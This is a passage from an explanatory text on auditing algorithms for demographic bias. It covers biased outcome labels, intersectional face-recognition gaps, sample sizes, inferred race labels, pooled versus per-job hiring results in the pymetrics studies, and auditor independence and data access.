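### When the recorded outcome is biased

All the error rates above treat the recorded outcome as the truth. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found a serious failure of this assumption in a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. Places were limited, so the health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most, but the algorithm predicted future medical spending. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them than on equally sick white patients. As a result, Black patients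 were less likely to be enrolled than white patients with the same medical need.

An auditor who compared the predictions with actual costs would have missed this bias. The algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared patients' scores with their health. Correcting it would have raised Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, a result also cited in *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*.

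*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. Any organisation can make the same mistake if it predicts something easy to record instead of what it cares about. A hiring model might predict managers' ratings, which could be biased. COMPAS's accuracy depends on which offences the police detect. If they detect a larger share of offences by Black people, the difference in recorded reoffending rates overstates the real one.

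To check for a biased outcome, the auditor can choose a second measure closer to the real goal and see whether it differs by group among people with the same score. In the health care case, this could be the number of active chronic conditions. The study of racial bias in health care data tested a way to compare possible outcomes before training a full model. It compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions in a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race, which was about 3% of the available data. If the auditor has no better measure, the report should state what the outcome leaves out.

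### Choosing groups and intersections

Results for women and for Black applicants can both look acceptable while Black women do badly. Suppose 100 White men, 100 White women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women apply for a job. Fifty people pass in each group except Black women, of whom 30 pass. The selection rate is 40% for women and 50% for men, so the impact ratio is 0.8. The ratio for Black applicants compared with White applicants is also 0.8. Neither ratio falls below four-fifths, but the ratio for Black women compared with any of the other three groups is 0.6.

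*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made testing such intersections a standard part of auditing. Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph, grouping faces by sex and by skin type on a dermatological scale. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Existing test sets had made this gap easy to miss, because 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in another were lighter-skinned. If darker-skinned women make up 5% of a test set, a 35% error rate among them adds less than two percentage points to the overall error rate.

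The direction of a gap can also change from one subgroup to another. Grother (2026) presented results for a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm in the June talk *Face Recognition*. When the stored photo showed someone in their early teens and the new one was taken ten years later, the algorithm missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males. Among adults, men were easier to recognise than women. A comparison by sex alone would average the two patterns.

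Unlike Gender Shades, NIST's face recognition tests measure how well a system decides whether two photos show the same person. A false positive wrongly matches two people, and a false negative fails to match two photos of one person. In 2019, NIST found hundredfold gaps between groups in false positive rates, but false negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of three (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, 2019).

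The systems have since become much more accurate, but large gaps remain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* analysed NIST's results from March 2025. The best system wrongly matched West African women over 65 about once in 50 comparisons, and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000. Across the ten best systems, the false positive rate for West Africans averaged about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans. According to the report, the chief scientist of one leading company said privately that the racial gaps the company sees in practice are closer to a factor of 1.5, but the scientist has a commercial interest.

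A ratio alone doesn't show how much a gap matters. If one group has two errors in a billion and another has one, few people will notice that the first rate is twice the second. But one error in 50 is common enough to affect many people.

Progress also varies by company. The Federation of American Scientists found that Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had reduced their gaps by region of birth, sex and age, while SenseTime's had grown. In NIST's separate tests of age-estimation software, demographic gaps were shrinking among the newest entries in May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

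### How many people the test needs

A gap between two groups can arise by chance, and the usual check for selection rates is a z-test. It divides the gap by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance if the true rates were equal. In the invented screener, 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women passed, so the combined pass rate is 0.44:

z = (0.50 − 0.38) / √(0.44 × 0.56 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.7

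A gap is significant at the 5% level only if z is above about 1.96, so this one is not significant. With 200 people in each group and the same pass rates, z would rise to about 2.4 and the gap would be significant.

A confidence interval shows the uncertainty more clearly. With 100 people per group, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 26 percentage points, and the interval for the impact ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.04, so the result is consistent with both no disparity and a severe one. With 200 per group, the intervals narrow to 2 to 22 points and 0.61 to 0.95.

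To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 12 points, the auditor needs about 270 people per group. Detecting a gap of five points, between 50% and 45%, takes about 1,600 per group, and a gap of two points takes nearly 10,000. The swap test could almost detect a two-point gap with 1,000 matched pairs. It needs far fewer cases because the two versions of an application have the same qualifications, while men and women in an ordinary comparison differ in many ways.

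Error rates are calculated from only part of each group, so they need even larger samples. The hospital's true positive rate of 0.80 for younger patients is based on 20 emergencies, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.92. The auditor should base the sample size on the number of people who have the outcome, not the number of records.

Combining attributes makes this problem much worse. Dividing 1,000 applicants by two sexes, four races and three age bands leaves about 42 people in each group, even if they are spread evenly. If the system makes no errors in a group of 20 people, its true error rate for that group could still be as high as 14%. Fisher's exact test is better than a z-test for such small groups because it calculates the probabilities directly instead of approximating them, but it can't make up for the lack of data.

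Small groups also produce extreme results by chance. If 24 groups of 20 people all have a true pass rate of 50%, the highest observed rate will typically be around 70% and the lowest around 30%, giving an impact ratio of roughly 0.4 with no bias. NIST's published table has the same weakness in principle, because it reports the ratio of the worst rate to the best across 50 combinations of region, age and sex. NIST has far more data than most auditors, with over a billion comparisons for false positives, but the Federation of American Scientists warns that NIST's estimates for the narrowest groups are noisy and that dividing one by another amplifies the noise.

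To get more data on small groups, an auditor can collect data for longer or deliberately include more people from those groups. A multilevel model can also help by pulling each small group's estimate towards the average for similar groups. This reduces false alarms but can hide a real problem in one group. Merging groups also enlarges the sample, though it may combine people whom the system treats differently. NIST combines countries within a region, such as China, Japan and Korea, but not whole continents. If a group remains too small, the auditor should publish its counts and interval, where privacy allows, and call the result inconclusive.

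### Missing group labels

Many organisations don't know which groups their applicants or patients belong to. Hall's law firm faced this problem when auditing a detector of deepfakes (realistic fake videos). Nobody had recorded the demographics of the people shown, and the face and body in a deepfake can come from people of different groups, so each needed its own label. Hall says some organisations cite privacy as a reason not to collect demographic data, a position he considers generally indefensible.

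The most direct method is to ask people, which respects how they describe themselves. An employer can collect the answers on a separate form and keep it from both the model and the recruiter. But people who expect discrimination may be less willing to answer, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Fixed categories may also fit some people badly, including those of mixed race. Official records contain errors too. In NIST's face database, 0.2% of people had different sexes recorded on different photos, either because their self-reported sex had changed or because of typing mistakes.

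Large US lenders often infer race with a method called Bayesian improved surname geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address. It starts with the racial mix of people who have the surname and adjusts it using the neighbourhood:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are White. An applicant with that surname lives in an area that is home to one in 100,000 of the country's Black residents and four in 100,000 of its White residents. The chance that the applicant is Black is then 0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4), or about 27%. This calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which may not hold. The estimate can also be wrong if the applicant took the surname through marriage.

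Errors in the inferred labels often make a disparity look smaller. Suppose 50 of 100 White applicants and 38 of 100 Black applicants pass, and the method mislabels 20% of each group at random. The pass rate will be 40.4% for the people it labels Black and 47.6% for those it labels White. The measured impact ratio is then 0.85 instead of 0.76, which puts it above the four-fifths threshold.

Errors that aren't random can exaggerate the disparity instead. Suppose the method correctly labels the 50 Black applicants from mostly Black neighbourhoods, of whom 30% pass, but labels the other 50 as White. If 46% of those other applicants pass, the true rate for Black applicants is still 38%, but the audit will report 30% and an impact ratio of 0.62.

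The auditor can use the probabilities as weights instead of giving everyone a single label, so that the applicant above counts as 0.27 of a Black applicant and 0.73 of a White one. Weighting keeps the uncertainty in the calculation but doesn't remove the bias. If a neighbourhood is half Black and half White and everyone in it shares a surname, each resident counts equally towards both groups, and any racial gap among them disappears from the estimate. The auditor should test the method on people who have stated their race and report how often it is wrong for each group.

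When labels are missing, the auditor can also report bounds, which are the best and worst results consistent with the data. Suppose 20 of the 200 applicants to the screener did not state their sex. Among the rest, 45 of 90 men and 34 of 90 women passed, and nine of the 20 with no stated sex also passed. If those nine were all men and the 11 who failed were all women, the impact ratio would be 0.62. If the nine were all women and the 11 were all men, it would be 0.97. With labels missing for only 10% of applicants, the result could therefore be anything from a serious disparity to almost none.

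These bounds require no assumptions about the people whose data is missing, but they quickly become too wide to be useful. At pymetrics, where only about 40% of applicants had stated their race, they would rule out very few possible results. The auditor can narrow them by assuming, for example, that people who did not answer passed at a rate within five percentage points of others in their group. The auditor should report that assumption and the original bounds beside the result.

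### Investigating a gap

Measuring a gap between groups does not reveal its cause, and the remedy depends on the cause. In face recognition, false negatives and false positives tend to have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor photography can raise false negatives, for instance when the lighting is too dim for dark skin or nobody adjusts the camera for very tall or short people. False positives differ between groups even with excellent photos, possibly because the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from some groups. Better photography could therefore fix the false negatives caused by poor photos but would do little about the gap in false positives.

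A group's false positive rate in a database search also depends on how many of its members are in the database. In NIST's test of searches through a large collection of photos, one algorithm's false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times its rate for Eastern European women. The collection held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman had more chances of a wrong match. But a group 3.4 times as large can't plausibly explain a rate 200 times as high. West African women also had a false positive rate 19 times that of Eastern European women, even though the collection contained fewer of them. The algorithm must therefore have been worse at telling people apart within some groups.

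The cut-off can be as important as the algorithm. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), the UK's measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photos of people taken in custody. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) stated that, at the cut-off police used, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the database. This true positive rate doesn't show how often the software suggests an innocent person.

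The false positive results were much worse. At a lower cut-off, searches for people who were not in the database returned a wrong match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. At some settings, the false positive rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women, as Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

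Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the cut-off, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. The drop in matches doesn't show how many useful leads were lost, because many of the matches removed by the higher cut-off could have been wrong. To judge the trade-off, an auditor would need the number of correct and incorrect matches for each group at each cut-off.

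The police were using a 2020 release of the software, and its age may also have contributed. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* noted that Cognitec's false match rate for its worst-performing group in NIST's tests had fallen from 1.9% in 2018 to 0.5% in 2024. The Home Office has bought replacement software from another company, Idemia. According to a second Home Office summary, the new software has settings with high accuracy and "no significant demographic variation in performance". This finding is more reassuring if the test could detect small differences and the police use those settings.

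## How pooled results can hide disparities

A vendor may sell models to hundreds of employers, each filling many different jobs. An auditor who pools all their results gets a large sample, but the pooled results can look fair even if the results for individual jobs do not.

### How pooling hides or creates a gap

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for each of two jobs at the same firm:

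| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 (against A) |
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 (against B) |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.0 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, and both gaps are statistically significant, but the pooled figures show no gap. The warehouse job's bias in favor of group A did not help the group A members who wanted the sales job, because different people applied for each job.

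Pooling can also create a gap that no single job shows. Suppose the sales job takes 60% of applicants from either group and the warehouse job takes 20%, but the groups apply in different proportions:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales job | 12 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 1.0 |
| Warehouse job | 16 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 1.0 |
| Both jobs pooled | 28 of 100 | 52 of 100 | 0.54 |

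Group A does worse overall only because most of its members applied for the job that is harder to get. Pooling can even reverse the comparison between groups. If the firm selected 13 of group A's sales applicants and 18 of its warehouse applicants, group A would do better than group B in both jobs, but its pooled rate would still be only 31%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

An auditor can split a pooled gap into two parts. Let w be the share of a group's applications that go to a particular job, and s the group's selection rate there. Then, adding up over all the jobs,

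pooled gap = Σ (average w) × (s for B − s for A) + Σ (w for B − w for A) × (average s)

where each average is the mean of the two groups' figures. The first sum is the part due to unequal treatment or performance within jobs, and the second is the part due to the groups applying for different jobs. In the second table, the first sum is zero and the second is 24 points, which is the whole gap. In the first table both sums are zero, because the gap of 20 points in one job cancels the gap of 20 points in the other. The split therefore detects a misleading mix of jobs, but only the separate results for each job reveal gaps that cancel.

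### The Northeastern University audit of pymetrics

Pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games, promised that every model it deployed would satisfy the four-fifths rule. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, reports how four computer scientists at Northeastern University examined that promise in summer 2020.

To build a model for a job, pymetrics had the employer's best current staff, typically 50 to 100 people, play the games. It trained the model to pick out applicants who played like them. It then tested the model on a "bias group", usually more than 10,000 earlier players who had stated their race and sex, with each demographic group equally represented. If any group's impact ratio fell below 0.8 at either of the two usual cut-offs, pymetrics was supposed to retrain the model or abandon it.

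The auditors received the source code, internal documents and the working files for seven completed models, plus the data for one of them. They found that the code calculated impact ratios correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They also tried and failed to trick the software into approving a biased model by feeding it manipulated data about an employer's staff. The software did not prevent a pymetrics employee from skipping the bias test, but the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second employee.

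The auditors also looked at missing data, because some groups of players skipped more games than others. Pymetrics filled the gaps with the median value for all players, which might not represent every group well. When the auditors filled the gaps in other ways, the impact ratios barely changed.

Pymetrics paid for the audit through a research contract with the university. Wilson has published the contract and its budget on a page called *Algorithm Audits*. The university received all the money before the auditors delivered their findings, and payment did not depend on the result. The auditors could publish unfavourable findings after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. Four pymetrics employees later co-wrote the peer-reviewed account, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), which states that these employees did not materially write or alter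 the audit's methods or results.

The pymetrics audit had a narrow scope. The auditors agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or the racial categories, and not to test intersectional groups such as Black women. They did not investigate whether the games predict performance at work, and they made no claims about models that pymetrics customised for particular clients. Within these limits, they were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed this audit".

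The audit's most important omission for actual applicants was that it did not examine Pymetrics's testing of models already in use. Wilson and colleagues acknowledged that the bias group might not resemble the people who apply for a particular job. Pymetrics said it retested its models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, which the auditors considered a reasonable safeguard.

A hypothetical example shows why the retesting matters. Suppose a model for a trading job passes 54% of the White players and 50% of the Black players in the bias group, so the ratio of the Black pass rate to the White pass rate is 0.93. Now suppose the White applicants play more like the firm's current traders than White players in general do, so 70% of them pass. If 50% of Black applicants still pass, the ratio falls to 0.71.

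### A pooled audit in 2023

Pymetrics' written procedure for adverse-impact testing, which Wilson and colleagues quote, called for testing each combination of position and location separately. But the published results were pooled. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), prepared for New York City's law on hiring tools, covers models that pymetrics used in 2022 for employers with a presence in the city. Pymetrics did the testing and BABL AI checked it. Across all the models, 50.7% of Black applicants, 50.8% of Asian applicants and 55.4% of White applicants scored 50 or higher, which counted as a pass. The impact ratios were 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants, and the overall verdict was "PASS".

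The labels for men and women are probably swapped in either the overall table or the breakdown by race. The overall table gives men the higher pass rate, 56.1% to 54.7%, but in the breakdown women passed more often than men in every racial group except Asian applicants. Simpson's paradox could produce that reversal, but it can't explain why the number of men differs. The overall table lists 197,821 men, while the men in the breakdown add up to 237,416. Adding up the breakdown also gives pass rates of about 56% for women and 55% for men, roughly the overall rates with the labels reversed. The mistake doesn't affect the racial comparison, but neither the vendor's testing nor the auditor's inspection caught it.

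### The same vendor, position by position

Bommasani and colleagues later obtained records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, dating from December 2018 to December 2022. Their agreement with pymetrics gave the company 30 days to review a draft and demand the removal of confidential information. If the findings were negative, pymetrics could also require the publication to describe its efforts to fix the problem. The researchers could not share the data, so others can check their published method but not rerun it on the same records.

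Bommasani and colleagues first pooled everything, as earlier research from pymetrics had done, and likewise found no group below four-fifths. They then applied the four-fifths rule and a corrected significance test to each position separately:

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
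| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The affected positions attracted more applicants than most, so a tenth of the positions account for a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Measured by people instead of applications, 30.7% of Black applicants and 18.5% of Asian applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact against their group. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, reports 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but these are shares of applications.

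At these positions, 11,513 more of the 39,986 applications from Black applicants would have passed if the models had recommended every group at the rate of the most-selected one. That is an average gap of 29 percentage points, five times the pooled gap of 5.8 points between Black and White applicants. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 of 115,317 applications, an average gap of 25 points.

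Grouping positions by occupation still hid disparities. Only architecture and engineering, a group with very few positions, fell below four-fifths, with ratios of 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. Computing and mathematical jobs passed with a ratio of 0.81 for Black applicants, even though 8 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact against them, compared with 2 of 64 in sales.

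The researchers explain why the pooled and separate results differ by imagining a model that selects a group too often for warehouse jobs and too rarely for finance jobs. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, said this was "roughly the pattern we found". The published figures support a weaker version of that claim. Only four positions showed adverse impact against White applicants, so severe gaps in opposite directions were rare. Pooling more likely diluted severe gaps in some positions with small gaps, or mild advantages, in the many others. The mix of jobs each group applied for may also have contributed, but the researchers did not publish a breakdown that would show how much.

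The Northeastern audit examined how pymetrics tested individual models before using them, not real applicants' results, so pooling also does not explain why the audit found no problem. The project page of Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless links to the audit's paper as an example of a study that treated the vendor's data as a whole.

### How well the finding holds up

Most applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low because they couldn't count affected applicants who gave no race and had to leave out positions with too little data. That expectation is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the percentages could be wrong in either direction, since applicants who state their race may play differently from those who don't.

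Pymetrics told the Northeastern auditors that over 75% of players answered its survey about race and sex, but some of the data was missing because employers had stopped the company from collecting those answers. If those employers had unusually fair or unfair models, the tested positions would not represent the rest.

The researchers tested only positions with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race, so the analysis for Black applicants covered 772 of the 1,746 positions. Even with 30 applicants, 15 in each of two groups, a gap must reach about 36 percentage points to be statistically significant, and more after correction for multiple tests. Many of the small positions counted as showing no adverse impact may have had too few applicants to show it.

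Without correction for multiple tests, many more positions showed adverse impact: 136 (17.6%) against Black applicants and 75 (8.5%) against Asian applicants. The corrected counts are the better estimate of how widespread the problem is, since no more than about four of the 82 positions should be false alarms. But an agency investigating one employer would not normally correct for the results of hundreds of others, and the researchers suggest that the uncorrected figures may be just as relevant to enforcement.

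Luck can't account for much of the difference between Black applicants and White and Hispanic applicants. Comparing each group with the most-selected group could also produce false alarms, since the highest of several rates is high partly by luck. But this would affect White and Hispanic applicants too, and the test found adverse impact against them in under 1% of positions.

The study counted "not recommended" as a rejection. This is usually a fair assumption, because each position drew an average of 2,404 applications and recruiters could hardly have read them all. But the researchers did not see whom the employers interviewed or hired. An employer that interviewed only the top tier of recommended applicants would have had a different impact ratio from the study's. The finding concerns the models' recommendations at one cut-off, and the final decisions could have been more or less unequal.

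Not every position falls under US law. The 2026 data include overseas jobs, a weakness Bana criticised in earlier research. London was the most common city among the applicants, and only 16% of them were recorded as living in the United States, though the country was missing for more than half. The disparities are just as real for applicants in London, but Title VII does not apply to a breach of the four-fifths rule there.

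Stanford HAI's claim that such tools "increase racial bias" goes further than the evidence, because the study did not compare the models' choices with those made by recruiters, or by any other method, from the same applicants. Bana told Smith that the paper contains no causal evidence, and her explanation, that some ways of playing the games act as proxies for race, is a guess.

Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, according to Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026), an article in Fortune. The vendor might reasonably have replied that the records cover four years, so a model it withdrew after a failed retest would still count against it. Without its retesting records, outsiders can't tell whether it found these gaps or what it did about them.

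### Choosing the level of analysis

An impact ratio is easiest to interpret when it compares people who competed for the same thing under the same rules. For hiring, that usually means one job at one employer, and Bommasani and colleagues read the US guidelines the same way. An employer buying a screening tool should therefore ask for results from jobs like its own, because a ratio averaged over other companies' vacancies is weak evidence of how the tool will treat its applicants.

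The vendor also needs results for each model. Pymetrics had 555 models for its 1,746 positions, and 42 of the models served more than one company. If a model's ratio is 0.75 at every employer that uses it, the model is the most likely cause. If the ratio is 0.75 at one employer and 0.95 at the others, the auditor should look at what differs at that employer, such as the applicants or the cut-off. In Smith's interview, Rishi Bommasani advised vendors to measure adverse impact for each model and advised employers to request the figures before buying.

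Analyzing each job separately assumes that applicants chose which job to apply for. Suppose instead that the firm's software sends each application to either the sales job or the warehouse job. In the second invented table, selection for each job would still look fair, but the software would have sent 80% of group A to the job with the lower chance of success. The pooled gap would then be the better evidence of discrimination. The auditor should treat the sorting as a separate decision and compare how often the software sends equally suitable members of each group to the sales job.

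Pooling can also reveal a disparity that is too small to detect one job at a time. Suppose a firm uses the same model to screen applicants for ten similar jobs. For each job, 20 people from group A and 20 from group B apply, and the model passes seven from group A and ten from group B. A gap of three people in one job could easily be chance. Over all ten jobs, the model passes 70 of 200 people from group A and 100 of 200 from group B, and a gap that size would rarely arise by chance.

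Pooling is safe in that example because both groups apply for the ten jobs in equal numbers and the gap is the same in each job. When the groups apply in different proportions, the auditor can calculate the gap within each job and then average the gaps, giving each job the same weight for both groups. This removes the effect of the job mix, but gaps in opposite directions can still cancel out, so the auditor should report the average alongside the result for each job.

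The auditor should choose the levels of aggregation before seeing the data. Otherwise, a vendor could pool jobs until the ratio rises above 0.8, or a critic could divide them until a ratio falls below it. Where privacy allows, the report should give the counts for every job alongside the pooled ratio. It should also state how many jobs had too few applicants to test and what share of all applicants those jobs received, so that readers don't assume the untested jobs passed.

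## The auditor's independence and access

An auditor can report every job separately only if the firm hands over the records for every job and lets the auditor publish the results. Both depend on the terms of the audit, and the firm often sets them.

### What makes an auditor independent

Raji and colleagues reviewed research on audits in other fields, and some of the strongest evidence concerns who chooses and pays the auditor. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool of government money rather than by the firm they were inspecting. Car owners who can choose where to take an emissions test tend to pick lenient inspectors and are less likely to return to a station that fails their car. Vendors have the same incentive to choose a lenient bias auditor, and auditors who want their business know this.

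Auditors may also hope to sell the firm other services. Enron, the US energy company, paid Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting. Many observers think Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client contributed to accounting that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. Emissions-testing stations with more chances to sell drivers other services were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. But one study found that such incentives did not lower the quality of independent experts' reports on company takeovers.

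A long relationship can also make auditors lenient. In nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. Changing the auditor every few years would avoid this, but each new auditor has to learn the firm's data, and studies of compulsory rotation have had mixed results.

If the company being audited controls the scope, even an honest auditor may miss problems. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. The audit covered the documentation for just one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. HireVue then made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the results. Raji and colleagues also criticise the pymetrics audit, because the company helped to frame the auditors' questions.

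Firms can also use a good result to distract from other problems. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a civil liberties group's test method. The claim did not address the legal actions over how Clearview collected its photographs.

Raji and colleagues argue that a third-party audit may be no different in practice from a first-party one if the firm chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and can ignore the findings. They would prefer a regulator or accreditation body to choose the auditor, or a central fund to pay. They also propose an oversight board like the one Congress created for US financial auditors after Enron. The board could discipline AI auditors and stop them from selling other services to the firms they audit.

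Raji and colleagues cite no comparable trial of AI auditors, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Independence also doesn't guarantee competence. In one study, food-safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made the inspectors more accurate and consistent.

### What each level of access allows

A swap test needs little access because the auditor writes the cases and only has to submit them to the system. Performance testing by group usually needs much more, because it depends on records about real people that the vendor or employer holds.

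| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Run swap tests on the public product; measure errors on the auditor's own labelled cases | The employer's settings, cut-off and applicants |
| Private test copy | Run swap tests on the employer's version and settings, with as many reruns as needed | Results for real applicants |
| Deployer's decision logs with group labels | Calculate selection rates at each stage, and error rates if the logs include later outcomes | Why the model produces a gap |
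| Code and training data | Trace a gap to an input, a biased outcome or missing data | What recruiters do with the scores |

Gender Shades tested performance by group without any company's records, because an outside auditor can collect and label photographs. Inventing applicants doesn't let an auditor measure a hiring screener's errors, since nobody can find out how those applicants would have performed in the job.

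An auditor who relies on a public interface can also lose access to it. New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising algorithm, for example, received a cease-and-desist order. The vendor can avoid this risk by providing a private test copy of the system, but it often can't provide the logs, because the employer holds the record of whom it interviewed. A full audit may therefore need both the vendor and the employer to cooperate.

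An auditor with black-box access can test a system only through its inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access has full access to its inner workings. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) found that most published audits of public-sector algorithms were black-box. An auditor with white-box access would still need the logs, because the screener's code might show that a career break lowers the score, but not how many women with career breaks applied.

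### How limited data distorts an audit

Even when an organisation shares its records, the auditor may get too few of them, or a version with details removed to protect privacy. Zaccour and colleagues measured the effect of these limits by simulating audits of two models. One used the records of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia to predict whether they would reoffend within three years. The other used 221,702 survey records to predict whether low-income people in New York State had public health insurance. A public agency might use the insurance predictions to find people who need help getting coverage.

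The researchers trained each model on 70% of the records and kept the rest for the audits, which looked for racial gaps. For the parole model they focused on selection rates, and for the insurance model on error rates. They then compared three kinds of access:

- The auditor receives only the totals for each group, like the hospital's table of alerts and outcomes. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only such totals when it investigated a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits in 2021, and its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.
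- The auditor receives individual records and either has the model's predictions or can run the records through the model.
- The auditor receives individual records but no predictions, and has to build a copy of the model from a description of its type and settings.

Group totals gave reliable results even with strong privacy protection. An organisation can protect individuals by adding random noise to each count, a method called differential privacy. In this study, the noise changed each count by an average of 1/ε people, where ε (epsilon) is the number that sets the amount of noise. With 1,000 people, results were reliable at an ε of 0.5, which changes each count by two people on average. With more than 5,000 people, results were reliable even at an ε of 0.05. But an auditor who has only totals can't break the data down in new ways. If the organisation provides separate totals by race and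 by sex, the auditor can't check the results for Black women.

Small samples were riskier. In one example from the parole model, the full data showed a seven-point gap that disadvantaged Black people, but more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, showed a gap in the opposite direction. Those error rates seem high, since by the usual formula random sampling alone would reverse a gap that size only about 1% of the time with 1,000 people and 5% with 500. The researchers also retrained the model repeatedly and resampled each sample, which probably added to the errors.

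Missing columns could mislead the auditor even in a large sample. When the researchers removed columns that the model relied on and ran the records through it, the parole results became unreliable once they had removed the five to seven least important columns, and the insurance results after two or three. Where the true disparity was large, the missing columns made it look smaller. An auditor who doesn't know which columns the model uses may not notice that any are missing. The organisation can avoid this problem by supplying the model's original predictions.

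The auditor's estimates were less reliable when gaps in the records affected one group more than the other. When the researchers deleted 1% of the disadvantaged group's entries for the model's five most important facts, only 72% of the estimates, on average, fell within the range from the full audit. The figure was 25% if the auditor had to build a copy of the model. This is a strict standard, because an estimate can fall just outside the range and still lead to the right conclusion.

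Synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real records, was the worst substitute for them. The researchers tried four generators. One of them, PrivBayes, always made treatment look equal, whatever the real disparity, and the other three made disparities look smaller than they were. The extreme cases were unrealistic because the researchers had created them by reassigning people's race, but synthetic data also hid the smaller disparities that the models had produced without reassignment.

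For an audit sample of the same size, using a copy of the model was about as reliable as using the model's own predictions. But the auditor had to use 70% of the records to train the copy, so the parole audit would have needed about 160% more data. The audit would also have failed if the organisation's description of the model was wrong.

Zaccour and colleagues tested these problems one at a time, on a yes-or-no prediction with known outcomes and no missing race labels. Real audits often have several at once, so their data may be even less reliable.

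### How a firm can shape the result

A firm that controls the evidence can improve its audit result without falsifying anything. It could leave out some offices, some months or the applicants who never finished. It could submit a different version of the model from the one in use, or report only the metric that looks best.

Suppose the screener passes 50% of men and 38% of women in the long run, and 100 men and 100 women apply each month. The long-run impact ratio is 0.76, but in any one month the ratio has about a 38% chance of reaching 0.8 by luck. If the vendor can pick the best of four months, the chance rises to about 85%, and every figure in the report will still be accurate.

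The main safeguard is that the auditor draws the sample. The employer provides a complete list of decisions for an agreed period, and the auditor selects cases at random. The auditor should also compare the length of the list with an independent count, such as the number of confirmation emails sent to applicants.

The auditor and the firm should agree on a written protocol that records the model version, the period, and the choices the auditor fixes in advance, such as the metrics and groups. The report should include every planned result and explain any changes to the plan.

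A protocol can't show whether the test copy matches the live system. To check, the auditor can take random applications from the employer's logs, run them through the copy and compare the new decisions with the recorded ones. If more decisions differ than the instability floor would explain, the copy or its settings probably differ from what the employer uses.

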